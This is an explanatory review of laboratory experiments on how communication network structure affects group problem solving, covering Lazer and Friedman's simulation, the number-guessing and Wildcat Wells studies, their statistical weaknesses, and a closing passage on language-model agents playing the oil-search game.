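# Laboratory experiments on network structure and collective problem solving by human groups

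## The claim that sparse networks search better

Laboratory experiments on network structure and collective problem solving test how the pattern of communication within a group affects the solutions it finds. A researcher gives the group a problem, decides who can see whose work, and records how good the answers become and how fast. In some of the earliest experiments, around 1950, Alex Bavelas and Harold Leavitt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had groups of five pool pieces of information by passing messages. Many later experiments more closely resemble research or product design. Everyone works on the same problem, and people who are linked can see each other's current solutions and copy one that is better than their own.

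That setting raises a practical question. If the members of a group can see each other's solutions, should they all see everything?

One theory holds that a group may do better in the long run if its members see less of one another's solutions. The faster a middling solution spreads, the sooner people drop unproven ideas that might have led to a better one. The best-known argument for this theory is a computer simulation that David Lazer and Allan Friedman published in 2007. The more obvious view is that well-connected groups do better, because news of a discovery travels faster when few people stand between the finder and everyone else, colleagues coordinate more easily, and nobody has to search for something that a colleague already has. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, count this view among the most influential theories of organisational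 communication.

### Two drawings and a landscape

In these experiments, a network is the pattern of links that determines whose solutions or messages each person can see. If six people sit around a table and each can see the work of all five others, they form a complete network, with fifteen links. If each can see only the work of the people immediately to the left and right, they form a ring, with six links. A person's neighbours are the people they are directly linked to, and the number of neighbours is the person's degree, which is five in this complete network and two in the ring.

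Average path length is the mean number of links on the shortest route between two members of the group. In the complete network it is 1. In the ring, A reaches B and F in one step, C and E in two, and D in three, so the average is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 5 = 1.8. The difference grows with the size of the group. For 100 people in a line, where each sees only the person on either side, the average is about 34, while in a complete network of 100 it is still 1. Researchers call a network with a short average path length efficient, which means only that a solution can reach everyone in few steps. They disagree about whether efficient networks also perform well.

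Clustering is the extent to which a person's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. It is at its maximum in the complete network and zero in the ring of six, where A's neighbours B and F cannot see each other. Path length can fall while clustering stays high. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) explains that adding a few long-range links to a tightly knit local network shortens the routes across it and leaves the local clusters in place.

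The solution landscape is the set of possible solutions, with their scores pictured as heights. A smooth landscape has one peak, and anyone who keeps moving uphill will reach it. A rugged landscape has many peaks, most of them local peaks, which are solutions that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) describes the usual picture of search on such a landscape as hill climbing. The searcher knows only the scores of nearby solutions, moves to a higher one, and repeats this until it gets stuck on the first peak it reaches, however low.

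### Exploration, exploitation and slow learners

The theory behind the simulation comes from the study of organisations. James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration, trying new possibilities, from exploitation, using and refining what an organisation already knows to work. An organisation needs both, but they compete for the same time and money, and exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably. Each gain in skill at a familiar activity makes unfamiliar ones look worse, so an organisation that simply learns from experience drifts towards exploitation. March judged that such learning tends to be effective at first but "self-destructive in the long run".

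Network researchers use "exploration" and "exploitation" more narrowly. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) defines exploration as developing a solution that nobody in the group had before, and exploitation as adopting one that somebody already has.

March backed the argument with an agent-based simulation, a computer model of how a group behaves when each simulated person follows fixed rules. In March's model, 50 individuals hold beliefs about 30 features of the world, and their organisation keeps an official code of beliefs. In each period, individuals shift towards the code with some probability, and the code shifts towards the majority view among individuals whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops. The final shared beliefs were more accurate when individuals adopted the code slowly, because the code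 can improve only by shifting towards the beliefs of people who differ from it, and slow learners keep their differing beliefs for longer.

In groups that mixed fast and slow learners, the slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge. The fast learners had more knowledge at every point before the end, so nobody had a private reason to learn slowly.

The individuals in March's model have no neighbours and influence one another only through the code. Their beliefs stay diverse because they learn from it slowly. Lazer and Friedman asked whether a network could also preserve diversity among people who copy eagerly, simply by slowing the spread of good solutions.

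### Lazer and Friedman's simulation

The model in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) has 100 agents, all working on the same problem. The details below come from *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014), in which Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf rebuilt the model with as few changes as they could. A solution is a string of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are 1,048,576 possible solutions. Each choice's contribution to the score depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other choices.

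K controls how rugged the landscape is. With K = 0 the choices are independent, so an agent can reach the single peak by setting each one to its better value. With K = 19 every choice affects the contribution of every other, so changing one gives the solution a new random score. A solution is a local peak if it scores higher than all 20 solutions one change away. The chance of that is 1 in 21, so the landscape has about 50,000 local peaks. Lazer and Friedman used a moderately rugged landscape between these extremes.

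If a neighbour's solution scores higher than an agent's own, the agent copies it whole. Otherwise, the agent changes one of its 20 choices at random and keeps the change if the score goes up. Copying can therefore move an agent across the landscape in one step, while its own search changes only one choice at a time. Lazer and Friedman ran the same agents on several networks, from the line, which has the longest possible average path length, to the complete network, which has the shortest, and tracked the average score of all 100 agents.

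Efficient networks led early and lost later. In the long run, the more efficient the network, "the lower the long-run performance of the system".

If all agents start from different random solutions and move at the same time, everyone in the complete network sees the best of the 100 starting solutions in the first round and copies it. The average score jumps, which explains the early lead, but solution diversity, the number of different solutions the group holds at one time, collapses almost at once. From then on the whole group works on one hill. Whenever all 100 agents have the same score, they all try random changes to the same solution, and the chance that nobody tries a particular one of the 20 possible changes is 0.95^100, or less than 1 per cent. So the group soon reaches the top of that hill, but it has no way of getting to any other. Researchers call this premature convergence, a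 group settling on one solution before anyone has found a better one.

In the line, a solution can spread only one person per round in each direction, so it takes 99 rounds to get from one end to the other. Meanwhile, people in distant parts of the line climb different hills. When two solutions meet, people adopt the higher one, but by then both have had a chance to improve. The group in the line therefore chooses among several climbs that are finished or well advanced, while the group in the complete network chooses the best of 100 starting points. This gives a hill that starts low but has a high peak some chance of winning in the line.

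In later modelling, the result holds only under some conditions. Herrmann and colleagues found that the line beats the complete network only on problems of moderate difficulty. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) found in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* that either kind of network can perform better, depending on how individuals copy. Akçakır and colleagues reproduced the original ranking with agents that only copy, but the ranking reversed with agents that pool their skills. The basic idea has lasted nonetheless, and Kevin Zollman reached a related one using a different model, in which scientists learn from each other's evidence. Hemmatian and colleagues still organise their 2026 review around the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and suggest that much of the argument over good and bad networks is about which of the two a given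 task rewards.

### Six people, worked by hand

The six people at the table can illustrate the effect if they follow the same kind of rule. Each person copies the best solution they can see if it scores higher than their own. Otherwise, they take one step and keep the change if it raises their score. Everyone moves at the same time. A starts on a local peak of 60. D starts at 50, on a slope that rises 10 points per step to a peak of 100. The other four start at 40.

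In the complete network, everyone sees A's score of 60 in the first round, and the other five copy it. Copying gains D 10 points immediately, the same as a step up the slope would have, but the rule always puts copying a better visible score first. All six are now on the same local peak, where no step helps and there is nobody better to copy, so the group stops at 60.

In the ring, A is opposite D. In the first round, B and F copy A, while C and E, who cannot see A, copy D's 50. D sees nothing better than 50, takes a step, and reaches 60. A's solution could reach D in the third round at the earliest, and by then D is at 70 and has no reason to copy it. After that, D's solutions spread toward A.

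| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average, ring | Average, complete network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 85.0 | 60.0 |
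| 6 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 93.3 | 60.0 |
| 7 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100.0 | 60.0 |

The complete network is ahead after one round and behind from the second onwards, which is Lazer and Friedman's pattern in miniature.

The ring can also fail, depending on where D sits. If D sits next to A, D copies the 60 in the first round here too. The person on D's other side has just copied D's old solution, but the 60 spreads one seat behind it and replaces it before anyone can improve on it. If the people at 40 find nothing by their own steps, this ring also ends at 60. Two of the five seats open to D are next to A, so with random seating the ring fails two times in five.

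The comparison between networks also depends on whether we measure the group's best solution or its average. With no links, D would still reach 100 in the fifth round, as in the ring, but A would stay at 60 forever. The group's best solution would be as good as in the ring, and its average would be much worse. On rugged landscapes, Akçakır and colleagues found that copying in a complete network lowered the best score that any member reached but raised the average, compared with solitary search. Lazer and Friedman measured the average, but someone who needs only one working design might care more about the best.

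### What people add

Lazer and Friedman simulated agents who copy a better solution when they see one and otherwise try to improve their own through small changes. Their results gave good reason to think that, on a moderately rugged landscape, such agents will end up with worse solutions in an efficient network than in a less efficient one. But the simulation assumes that agents behave this way, so it provides no evidence on whether people do.

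In the six-person example, the ranking of the two networks reverses if one person declines to copy for a single round. Suppose that D, in the complete network, ignores A's 60 for one round and takes a step instead. D then reaches 60, level with the rest, and 70 a round later. The others then copy D. D reaches 100 in the fifth round and the whole group does so in the sixth, two rounds sooner than in the ring.

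Real people can depart from the rule in other ways. They may copy half of a solution, return to an idea they gave up earlier, make a large jump where the agents take a step, or stop searching because a neighbour seems to be doing the work. Brackbill and Centola name three features that an experiment must reproduce to test the simulation under its own assumptions: people search by small improvements, they have an incentive to improve every time, and they learn from each other only how good a solution is, with the option of adopting it. They attribute conflicting results in the literature to studies that relaxed at least one of these features. That is fair, but an experimenter who builds all three into the software learns only whether the network effect holds for people who have little choice but to act like the agents. Finding out whether people would act that way anyway requires a looser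 design.

Observing existing teams would be a poor substitute for either design. Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2025) point out in *Experimenting with Networks* that people often prefer the company of similar people, so a dense team and a sparse one may differ in many ways besides their links. In a laboratory, the researcher assigns the links and can hold them fixed, but laboratory networks are sometimes small and artificial, with little money at stake.

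### Why the group is the unit of evidence

When the people in the complete network of six stop changing their solutions, all six score 60. Five of them got their solution from A, so the six scores are only one result. Treating them as six independent observations in a statistical test would greatly overstate the evidence.

Chandrasekhar and Jackson make the point generally: correlation between linked people reduces the effective number of observations. The usual correction shows by how much. If there are g groups of m people, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two members of the same group, the g × m people are worth about

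g × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. Take 16 groups of 10. If members of a group were no more alike than strangers, ρ would be 0 and the experiment would have 160 observations. At ρ = 0.5 it has 29. At ρ = 1, where everyone in a group ends on the same solution, it has 16. Copying pushes ρ towards 1, and copying is what these experiments are about.

*Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization*, a guide for researchers in obesity and nutrition, lists the same mistake as a frequent one in studies that assign whole schools or cages of animals to a treatment and then analyse the individual children or animals. The mistake makes the p values artificially small. Comparing a single ring with a single complete network would be worse still, because no number of participants could separate the effect of the links from the luck of that one group. A ring of six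 may finish at 100 or at 60 depending on where D sits.

The remedy is to run many separate groups and compare them, which is expensive. Brackbill and Centola recruited 180 people and obtained eight pairs of groups, and they rightly ran all their statistical tests at the level of the group. If network structure made no difference, the same network would still do better in all eight pairs about once in 128 experiments (2 in 2^8). A split of at least seven to one would occur by chance 7 per cent of the time, so if even one pair went the other way, a simple count of wins would miss the customary 5 per cent threshold.

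## Guessing hidden numbers (2008)

Psychologists at Indiana University were already asking students at networked computers to guess numbers two years before Lazer and Friedman published their simulation. *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2005), a conference paper, gave a first account of this work. The journal article of the same name (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) included more experiments and some different figures.

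A game lasts 15 rounds. In each round, everyone has 20 seconds to type a number between 0 and 100. A hidden curve converts the number into a score, which on most curves lies between 0 and 50, and the computer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each person then sees their own guess and score and those of their neighbours.

The groups had between 5 and 18 members, with a median of 12. Participants were undergraduates who took part for course credit and were told to collect as many points as they could. They could copy a neighbour by typing the neighbour's number, but the software did not push them to copy or limit them to small steps, so they could depart from the rule that Lazer and Friedman gave their agents.

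Mason and colleagues used four kinds of curve. One has a single broad peak, another has two equally high peaks, and a third has three peaks, one somewhat higher than the other two. The hardest is the needle, which has a broad local peak worth 50 points and a very thin peak elsewhere worth 70. Those heights come from a reanalysis of the data by Sloman, Goldstone and Gonzalez (2019), *Complex exploration dynamics from simple heuristics in a collective learning environment*.

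### Four networks

One of the four networks was complete. The other three were sparse, with about 1.3 links per person, so a group of 12 had about 16 links instead of the complete network's 66. The random network linked randomly chosen pairs, provided that everyone was connected to everyone else by some route. The lattice was a ring with a few extra links between people two places apart, so all contact was local.

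The last is a small-world network, in which a few long-range links shorten the routes between people but most of the local clustering remains. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, who described such networks in 1998, made them by randomly moving a few links of a regular lattice. Mason and colleagues instead added a few links to the ring, each between people at least three places apart.

### Two equal peaks

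On the curve with two equal peaks, people working alone would have no reason to favour the same one. If 12 people chose between the peaks independently and with even chances, ten or more would choose the same peak only about 4 per cent of the time. Mason and colleagues found that members of a group tended to converge on similar solutions anyway. So people follow one another in this task even when they gain nothing by it. This does no harm when the peaks are equal, but on a curve with unequal peaks it could leave a group on the lower one.

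### One peak and three peaks

The table gives the conference figures. The two right-hand columns show the share of people whose guesses were within one standard deviation of the best peak, averaged over all 15 rounds.

| Network | Average path length | Clustering | At the best peak, one-peak curve | At the best peak, three-peak curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 | 82% | 53% |
| Small-world | 2.61 | 0.09 | 80% | 67% |
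| Random | 2.57 | 0.37 | 77% | 40% |
| Lattice | 3.08 | 0.35 | 66% | 43% |

On the single peak, the networks differed significantly (F(3,50) = 4.19, p = 0.01), but mainly because the lattice lagged. The complete network's small lead over the small-world and random networks was not significant. The networks did not differ in how soon the first member reached the peak, but they did differ in how fast the rest followed. Nearly 80 per cent of people were at the peak by the third round in the other three networks, but not until the ninth in the lattice. With only one peak, whoever has the highest score is on the right one, so fast copying helps the group and carries no risk.

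On the problem with three peaks, the small-world network did best (F(3,53) = 5.69, p < 0.005). The first member to find the best peak took 3.5 rounds on average, compared with 5.1 in the complete network (t(21) = 2.9, p < 0.05). By the ninth round, close to 80 per cent of the members of small-world groups were at that peak. The other networks reached that share only in the last round, if at all.

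Mason and colleagues explain this by premature convergence. People in the complete network adopted the first good solution anyone found, which was the best one only a third of the time. Goldstone, Roberts and Gureckis, in *Emergent Processes in Group Behavior*, describe such a group as "acting like a single explorer". In the small-world network, people on different parts of the ring could settle on different peaks, and once somebody found the best one, news of it spread across the ring through the long links. The lattice also kept its regions separate, but news of the best peak had to pass from person to person around the ring.

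The explanation is plausible, but the network measurements fit it imperfectly. The small-world network had almost no clustering, because a plain ring has none and the long links joined people who had no neighbours in common. The random network had far more clustering and practically the same average path length, yet it did worst. If small local cliques protected a group from premature convergence, the random network should have done better than it did. Unlike the random network, the small-world network was built on a ring, an orderly arrangement in which some people are near each other and others far apart. Mason and colleagues appeal to this spatial order, but none of their comparisons isolates it.

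The timing was also the reverse of that in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, where the complete network led early and lost later. In this experiment, Goldstone and colleagues note, the small-world groups' advantage over the complete network showed mainly in the first half of the game. People in the complete network could recover because, unlike the simulated agents, they could leave a local peak. A group needed only one "adventurous (or bored) participant", as Mason and colleagues put it, to try a number far away.

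### The needle

On the needle curve, the lattice did best. The broad local peak is easy to find and looks like a complete success, since most people never see a higher score. In the complete network everyone soon learns of it, while in the lattice people who have not yet heard keep trying other numbers. Sloman and colleagues checked this by measuring the spread of each person's guesses. On the needle curve, people explored less than the average for the whole data set in the complete network and more than that average in the lattice.

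The incentives made the local peak even more tempting. Someone earning 50 points a round who tries a distant number and scores nothing loses 50 points. Finding the thin peak would bring 20 extra points a round, so it would take two and a half rounds there to make up for one failed guess. The neighbours of whoever finds it get the number without risking points themselves. A person following the instruction to collect points could sensibly stay put, even though the group would benefit if somebody kept looking.

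The complete network did best on the one-peak curve, the small-world network on the three-peak curve and the lattice on the needle curve. Mason and colleagues conclude that local cliques help when broad exploration is useful, and long-range connections help when less exploration is needed. This broadly agrees with Lazer and Friedman, but on the three-peak curve the lattice, the least efficient of the four networks, did worse than the complete network.

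### How firm the results are

The study's conference paper reports 112 groups and 1,358 people, but the journal article reports exactly half as many for the same experiment, 56 groups and 679 people. The smaller figures look right, because the conference paper's tests use 54 results for the one-peak curve and 57 for the three-peak curve, about as many as 56 groups would produce if each supplied one result per curve. The conference paper probably counted every group twice.

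The journal article also uses a stricter measure of success, counting only guesses within half a standard deviation of the best peak. By this measure, the random network, rather than the lattice, comes last on the single peak. More seriously, the journal article's follow-up test does not confirm that small-world groups found the best of three peaks sooner than complete ones. The conference result was already weak. Its t of 2.9 with 21 degrees of freedom gives a p value of about 0.009, but four networks make six possible pairs, and the simplest correction, multiplying by six, raises the p value to about 0.05.

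Each comparison involved few groups. After dropping incomplete games, Sloman and colleagues counted 9 groups on the complete network, 12 on the small-world network, 20 on the random network and 11 on the lattice for the three-peak curve. The single peak had 11 to 19 groups per network. The needle had more, with 18 to 28 per network, but those counts pool two experiments that used different versions of the curve.

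Mason and colleagues correctly ran their main comparisons at the level of the group. However, their test of how tightly guesses clustered on the single peak has 791 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to counting 53 groups once in each of 15 rounds. A group's guesses in one round depend heavily on its guesses in the previous round, so the p value (below 0.001) overstates the evidence.

Another weakness of the conference design is that each of its eight series combined a network with a curve that had its own position for the best peak. If the best of the three peaks lay near a number that people like to try early, the network paired with it would look quick for reasons unrelated to its links. Participants made their first guess before seeing any neighbour's score, so a difference in discovery after only three to five rounds may reflect the position of the peak.

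Noise in the scores matters most when two peaks are nearly the same height. If the best peak is 5 points higher than a local one and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5, someone who sees one score from each peak will rank them wrongly about 24 per cent of the time. People in the complete network see many more scores and can average out some of the error, but they also have more chances to see a misleadingly high score and follow it.

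The complete network differs from the others in number of neighbours as well as path length. In a group of 12, each person in the complete network has 11 neighbours, while people in the sparse networks have between two and three on average. Sloman, Goldstone and Gonzalez point out in *A Social Interpolation model of group problem-solving* that members of the complete network therefore see much more information in every round. Comparing it with the lattice cannot separate the effect of having more neighbours from the effect of shorter routes. The later oil-search experiment gave everyone the same number of neighbours, partly for this reason.

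Finally, the problem is tiny, with only 101 whole numbers to try. A group of 12 makes 180 guesses in 15 rounds, so if the members divided the range between them, they could test every number by the ninth round. Lazer and Friedman's agents faced more than a million possible solutions. The curve is also one-dimensional, so people can guess between two good numbers but cannot join the best half of one solution to the best half of another.

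### What people did with their neighbours' scores

Sloman and colleagues reanalysed 205 games to see how people moved after each score. People tended to stay close to a guess that had scored well, or better than the one before, and to move further away after a poor score. The score they treated as good depended on the curve. On the curve with three peaks, where decent scores are common, they held out for a relatively high score before settling. On the needle they settled for a smaller fraction of the maximum, presumably because few of them had seen any sign that 70 was possible. People moved more after an exceptionally large gain than after a moderate one, as if the large gain had raised their expectations of the curve.

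Based on inspecting the plots, Sloman and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped exploring at about the same score in every network. If so, people in the lattice may have searched longer because they took longer to find a score that satisfied them, not because the lattice made them more adventurous.

Their later Social Interpolation Model turns the idea into a simulation. An agent estimates what each number i is worth by averaging over all the numbers j from 0 to 100, giving more weight to those close to i:

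value(i) = Σ w(j) S(i, j) P(j) / Σ w(j) S(i, j), where S(i, j) = exp(−((i − j)/c)²)

P(j) is the score the agent saw at j in the last round. For numbers that neither the agent nor a neighbour tried, P(j) is a default expectation, Λ. With a larger c, a score at one number affects estimates for more distant numbers. The weight w(j) is β for the agent's own guess and 1 for every other number. The agent then picks its next number at random, with each number's probability proportional to the square of its estimated value.

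For example, suppose an agent guessed 32 and scored 66, while its neighbours scored −3 at 20 and 45 at 80. With c = 10, Λ = 10 and β = 5, the agent values the untried number 40 at 17.4. If it gave its own score no extra weight (β = 1), the value would be 11.7. Copying in this model happens through these values rather than as a separate act. A neighbour's high score makes the whole area around that neighbour's guess more attractive, and two neighbours scoring well in the same area make it more attractive still.

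Sloman and colleagues simulated groups of 15 such agents on the original curves and networks. The complete network did best on the single peak and worst on the needle, as it had with people. On three peaks, no network clearly did best, so the model does not reproduce the small-world advantage. That advantage is also the least certain of the human results. Averaged over all the settings they tried, agents that gave extra weight to their own scores did better on the single peak and worse on the two harder curves.

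They did not formally compare the model with rival models, so it shows how the human pattern could arise, but not how much weight the students actually gave to one another's scores. When the model's agents expected untried numbers to score well, the complete network did as well on the needle as the sparser lattice. Sloman and colleagues suggest that a team leader who wants more exploration might change what people expect from untried options instead of changing the network.

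## Searching a map for oil (2012)

After the number-guessing study, Winter Mason built a larger search game with Duncan Watts, called Wildcat Wells, in which sixteen people look for oil under a desert. Mason and Watts (2012) report 256 games played over the web in *Collaborative learning in networks*. They chose a landscape of the kind that should favour inefficient networks if Lazer and Friedman were right, but efficient networks did better.

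A game lasts 15 rounds. In each round, every player picks a spot on the map, by clicking on it or typing its coordinates, and earns the points hidden there. From the second round on, players see every spot they have tried and the points it earned, along with the same record for three other players. *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation* (Mason, Suri and Watts, 2014), which reused the data, describes the landscape as a main peak on a noisy background. The noise creates small local peaks all over the map.

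Searching the map is a much larger problem than searching the line of 101 numbers. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) rebuilt the game for AI agents on a 101 by 101 grid, which has 10,201 spots. A group of 16 can try at most 240 of them. In their simulations of players who guessed at random for a whole game, somebody hit a spot worth at least 99 of the possible 100 points in only 54 of 480 games. This rate implies about five such spots per map.

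The players came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and their pay depended on their points. In *Individual vs. Group Success in Social Networks*, a talk on what appears to be the same game, Mason (2011) explained that players could copy a neighbour's choice exactly and get the same reward. Copying was therefore safe, unlike in the number-guessing game, where scores were noisy. Nothing in the software made players copy loosely or avoid copying.

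### Three neighbours for everyone

Mason and Watts varied the length of the routes between players while keeping the number of people each player could see the same, which the number-guessing study had not done. They used eight networks of 16 people that differed only in how the links were arranged. Each person had three neighbours, so every network had 24 links.

The average path length runs from 2.20 in the most efficient network to 3.87 in the least efficient. The lower figure is the smallest possible for 16 people with three neighbours each. Each neighbour has two other links, so a person can have at most six people two steps away. At least six of the other fifteen must then be three or more steps away, so the average cannot fall below (3 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 6 × 3) / 15 = 2.2.

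When the number of links is fixed, routes become longer if more of the links join people who are already close in the network. A link between two of a person's neighbours does not help that person reach anyone new. Networks with long routes therefore tend to contain tight clusters, and He and colleagues note that clustering ranks the eight networks in much the same order as path length does. The experiment therefore cannot show which property matters, and Shore, Bernstein and Lazer later reinterpreted its result in terms of clustering.

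Mason and Watts ran 29 sessions. In each session the players played eight games, one on each network, in random order and in random positions, for a total of 232 games. Because each session used all eight networks, a session full of skilled players raised the scores of all of them. In the other 24 games, 16 people searched the same kind of map with no neighbours and no shared information.

Only 130 people filled the 4,096 places in these games, so the average player took part in more than 31 games. Mason, Suri and Watts tested whether this experience had an effect and found that experienced players earned no more than newcomers in rounds before their neighbours had found the main peak. The repeat players do not bias the comparison between networks, since everyone in a session played on all eight. But the results come from a small group of volunteers who played the same game many times.

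### Who earned more

The average player did better in groups with a network than in groups of people searching alone, because a good spot found by one player could spread to the others. This result does not show whether the best spot found in the networked groups was any better.

Efficient networks outperformed inefficient ones. Mason had reported in the earlier talk that decentralised networks were best for the group, and that even people in the best position in a hierarchical network earned only about as much as those in an average position in a decentralised one.

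He and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by reanalysing the 232 networked games. They fitted a single straight line to the games' average scores per player per round, with path length as the only predictor. The slope was −4.65 points for each extra step of average path length. The extreme networks differ in average path length by 3.87 − 2.20 = 1.67 steps, so the implied gap between their scores is 4.65 × 1.67, or about 8 points per player per round. Over 15 rounds, that comes to about 116 points per player.

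Slower news could account for a gap of that size even if the groups made the same discoveries. In a simplified example with invented numbers, one player finds a peak worth 100 points early in the game, and everyone else earns 40 points a round until they hear of it and copy it. The news arrives an average of 1.67 rounds later in the least efficient network than in the most efficient one. A player loses 60 points for each round of waiting, so the extra delay lowers the other players' average total by about 100 points, or nearly 7 per round over the 15-round game.

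This result is hard to compare with Lazer and Friedman's because total earnings over 15 rounds give early and late rounds equal weight. Efficient networks lead early in the simulation, and that lead could be enough to win on total earnings if the game stopped soon enough. A lasting lead would count against the simulation. A round-by-round plot of each network's distance from the average of all eight shows that, in the human games, the two most efficient networks rise further above the average and the two least efficient fall further below it, with no sign of a reversal. This is evidence against the simulation's prediction as far as round 15, when the games ended.

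### One slope, two p-values

He and colleagues tested the slope in two ways, both of which give a value of −4.65. Treating each of the 232 games as one observation, as Mason and Watts had done, gives p = 0.010. Averaging the 29 games on each network and fitting the line to the eight averages gives p = 0.082.

The p-values differ because path length takes only eight values. A network might suit the game for a reason unrelated to its average path length, such as having no single link that carries all traffic between two halves. All 29 games on that network would then tend to have high scores, and the test by game would count them as 29 separate pieces of evidence about path length. The test by network counts them once. Treating games on the same network as independent observations is the same mistake as treating members of the same group that way.

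Part of the change comes from the standard error, which rises from 1.79 to 2.21. That alone would take the p-value to about 0.04. The rest comes from having so few points. To pass the customary 5 per cent threshold, a slope must be 1.97 standard errors from zero with 232 games, but 2.45 with eight averages. The human slope is 2.10 standard errors from zero.

The stricter test is the right one for a claim about path length in general, rather than about these eight networks. On that test, the data are compatible with anything from a gap of about 17 points in favour of the most efficient network to 1 point against it. The test may be too strict, though, because the eight averages scatter around the line only a little more than ordinary differences between games would make them, and chance alone would produce that much scatter about one time in six. Each game in a session also had its own map,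 which adds random variation to every network's average. A comparison within sessions would at least remove the differences between sets of players.

The results from human groups clearly favour efficient networks but don't settle the question. The evidence against Lazer and Friedman's prediction that inefficient networks do better is stronger than the evidence that efficient networks do better, because a sizeable advantage for inefficient networks fits these data badly.

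### What exploring costs

A player who sees a neighbour on a good spot can copy that choice or try somewhere new. Mason and Watts found that copying raised the player's own score, while exploring helped the group. They call this a social dilemma, in which each person does best by doing what is worse for the group.

An invented example shows how much the two interests can differ. In round 5 everyone is on a spot that yields 60 points, an untried spot yields 40 on average, and the main peak yields 100. A player who tries a new spot therefore loses 20 points on average in that round. If the spot is the peak, the player earns 40 extra points in each of the ten remaining rounds, 400 in all. The gamble is worth taking for the player only if the chance of finding the peak is above 5 per cent.

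But the other fifteen players can copy the discovery as soon as it reaches them, and in the most efficient network they would gain another 5,280 points in total. The gamble is therefore worth taking for the group if its chance of success is above about 0.35 per cent. When the chance is between 0.35 and 5 per cent, players who care only about their own points should stay where they are, even though the group would be better off if they took the gamble.

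A discovery is also worth less later in the game, because fewer rounds remain to benefit from it. Accordingly, players mostly explored in the early rounds and increasingly copied their most successful neighbour in the later ones. Experienced players explored more than newcomers at the start of a game and cut back faster towards the end.

Mason, Suri and Watts suspect that players explored early for strategic reasons, because generous players would have had no reason to stop. That is plausible, but a purely selfish player would also explore early and copy late. The researchers add that players may not have noticed the dilemma, because nothing in the game presents it as one of cooperation. Because players chose how often to return, the researchers offer these findings about experience as hypotheses for later experiments.

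### Why people did not behave like the agents

Mason and Watts attribute the success of efficient networks to how individuals chose between exploring and copying. They found that these choices depended on the network, on strategic considerations and on how much the peaks differed in value. As He and colleagues restate this explanation, people copied their neighbours only partly and inexactly, so the group stayed diverse enough to benefit from information that spread quickly without everyone settling on the first decent spot.

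In round 2, people copied far less often than Lazer and Friedman's agents would have. When first guesses are random, an agent with three neighbours has the best of the four scores only a quarter of the time, so it would copy 75 per cent of the time. According to the curve that Mason, Suri and Watts fitted to the human choices, a newcomer copied only about 9 per cent of the time and explored the other 91 per cent. By round 15, exploring had fallen to about 52 per cent.

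These figures cover only rounds in which none of the player's neighbours had found the main peak. Mason, Suri and Watts left out the other rounds because an experienced player who sees the peak may realise there is nothing left to look for. The agents, by contrast, copy a small improvement as readily as a large one. The 9 per cent comes from a smooth curve fitted to all the rounds, not a count from round 2, but it is so far below 75 per cent that this matters little.

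The network made little difference to how often people explored. On average, players whose neighbours had not found the peak explored in 72 to 75 per cent of their choices, depending on the network. People in efficient networks seem to have explored about as much as people in other networks, but heard sooner when somebody found the peak.

Over all rounds, including those after someone had found the peak, He and colleagues put the human copying rate at 54 per cent. They count a choice as copying if it falls within three grid units of any neighbour's previous choice. This overstates deliberate imitation late in the game, because two neighbours who have both settled on the peak count as copying each other every round they stay there. Even so, the groups never converged on one spot, though the average distance between two players' choices fell from 43 grid units in the first round to 10 in the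 last.

These results show that people copied less than the agents do. It is hard to tell whether this is why efficient networks performed better, because Mason and Watts did not assign some groups to copy more than others. The shape of the map may also have contributed, since a group that lands on a small rise in a noisy background has more reason to leave than a group on the needle curve's broad local peak. Later models, such as the one in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reconcile the human result with the 2007 simulation by changing how agents copy.

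### Language models on the same eight networks

An indirect test of the copying explanation is to give the game to players who copy more than people do. He and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI published in 2025 with downloadable weights. Sixteen instances of the model played on each of the eight networks. Before every choice, each instance received its own record, the records of its three neighbours and an instruction to maximise its own total points.

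He and colleagues generated 60 new maps at three levels of difficulty because the original maps are not public. Every map has a single highest peak of 100. The easiest maps have no other planted peaks, while the hardest have eight, with heights between 70 and 85. Each kind of agent played all 60 maps on all eight networks, for a total of 480 games per kind.

For comparison, they wrote two simpler programs that fit a smooth statistical surface to all the scores they have seen. For each spot x, the surface gives an estimated score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The upper-confidence agent picks the spot with the highest value of

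μ(x) + κσ(x)

where κ sets how much it values the unknown. With κ = 2, a spot estimated at 55 with an uncertainty of 10 scores 75, and narrowly beats a spot estimated at 70 with an uncertainty of 2, which scores 74. The expected-improvement agent picks the spot that promises the largest average gain over the best score seen so far.

In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, the language model chose the exact centre of the map as its first move. When all sixteen players choose the same spot, they learn no more in the first round than one player would, and the group has no diversity for any network to preserve. He and colleagues therefore ran a second version with one extra sentence in the first round, telling each copy to choose its first spot at random.

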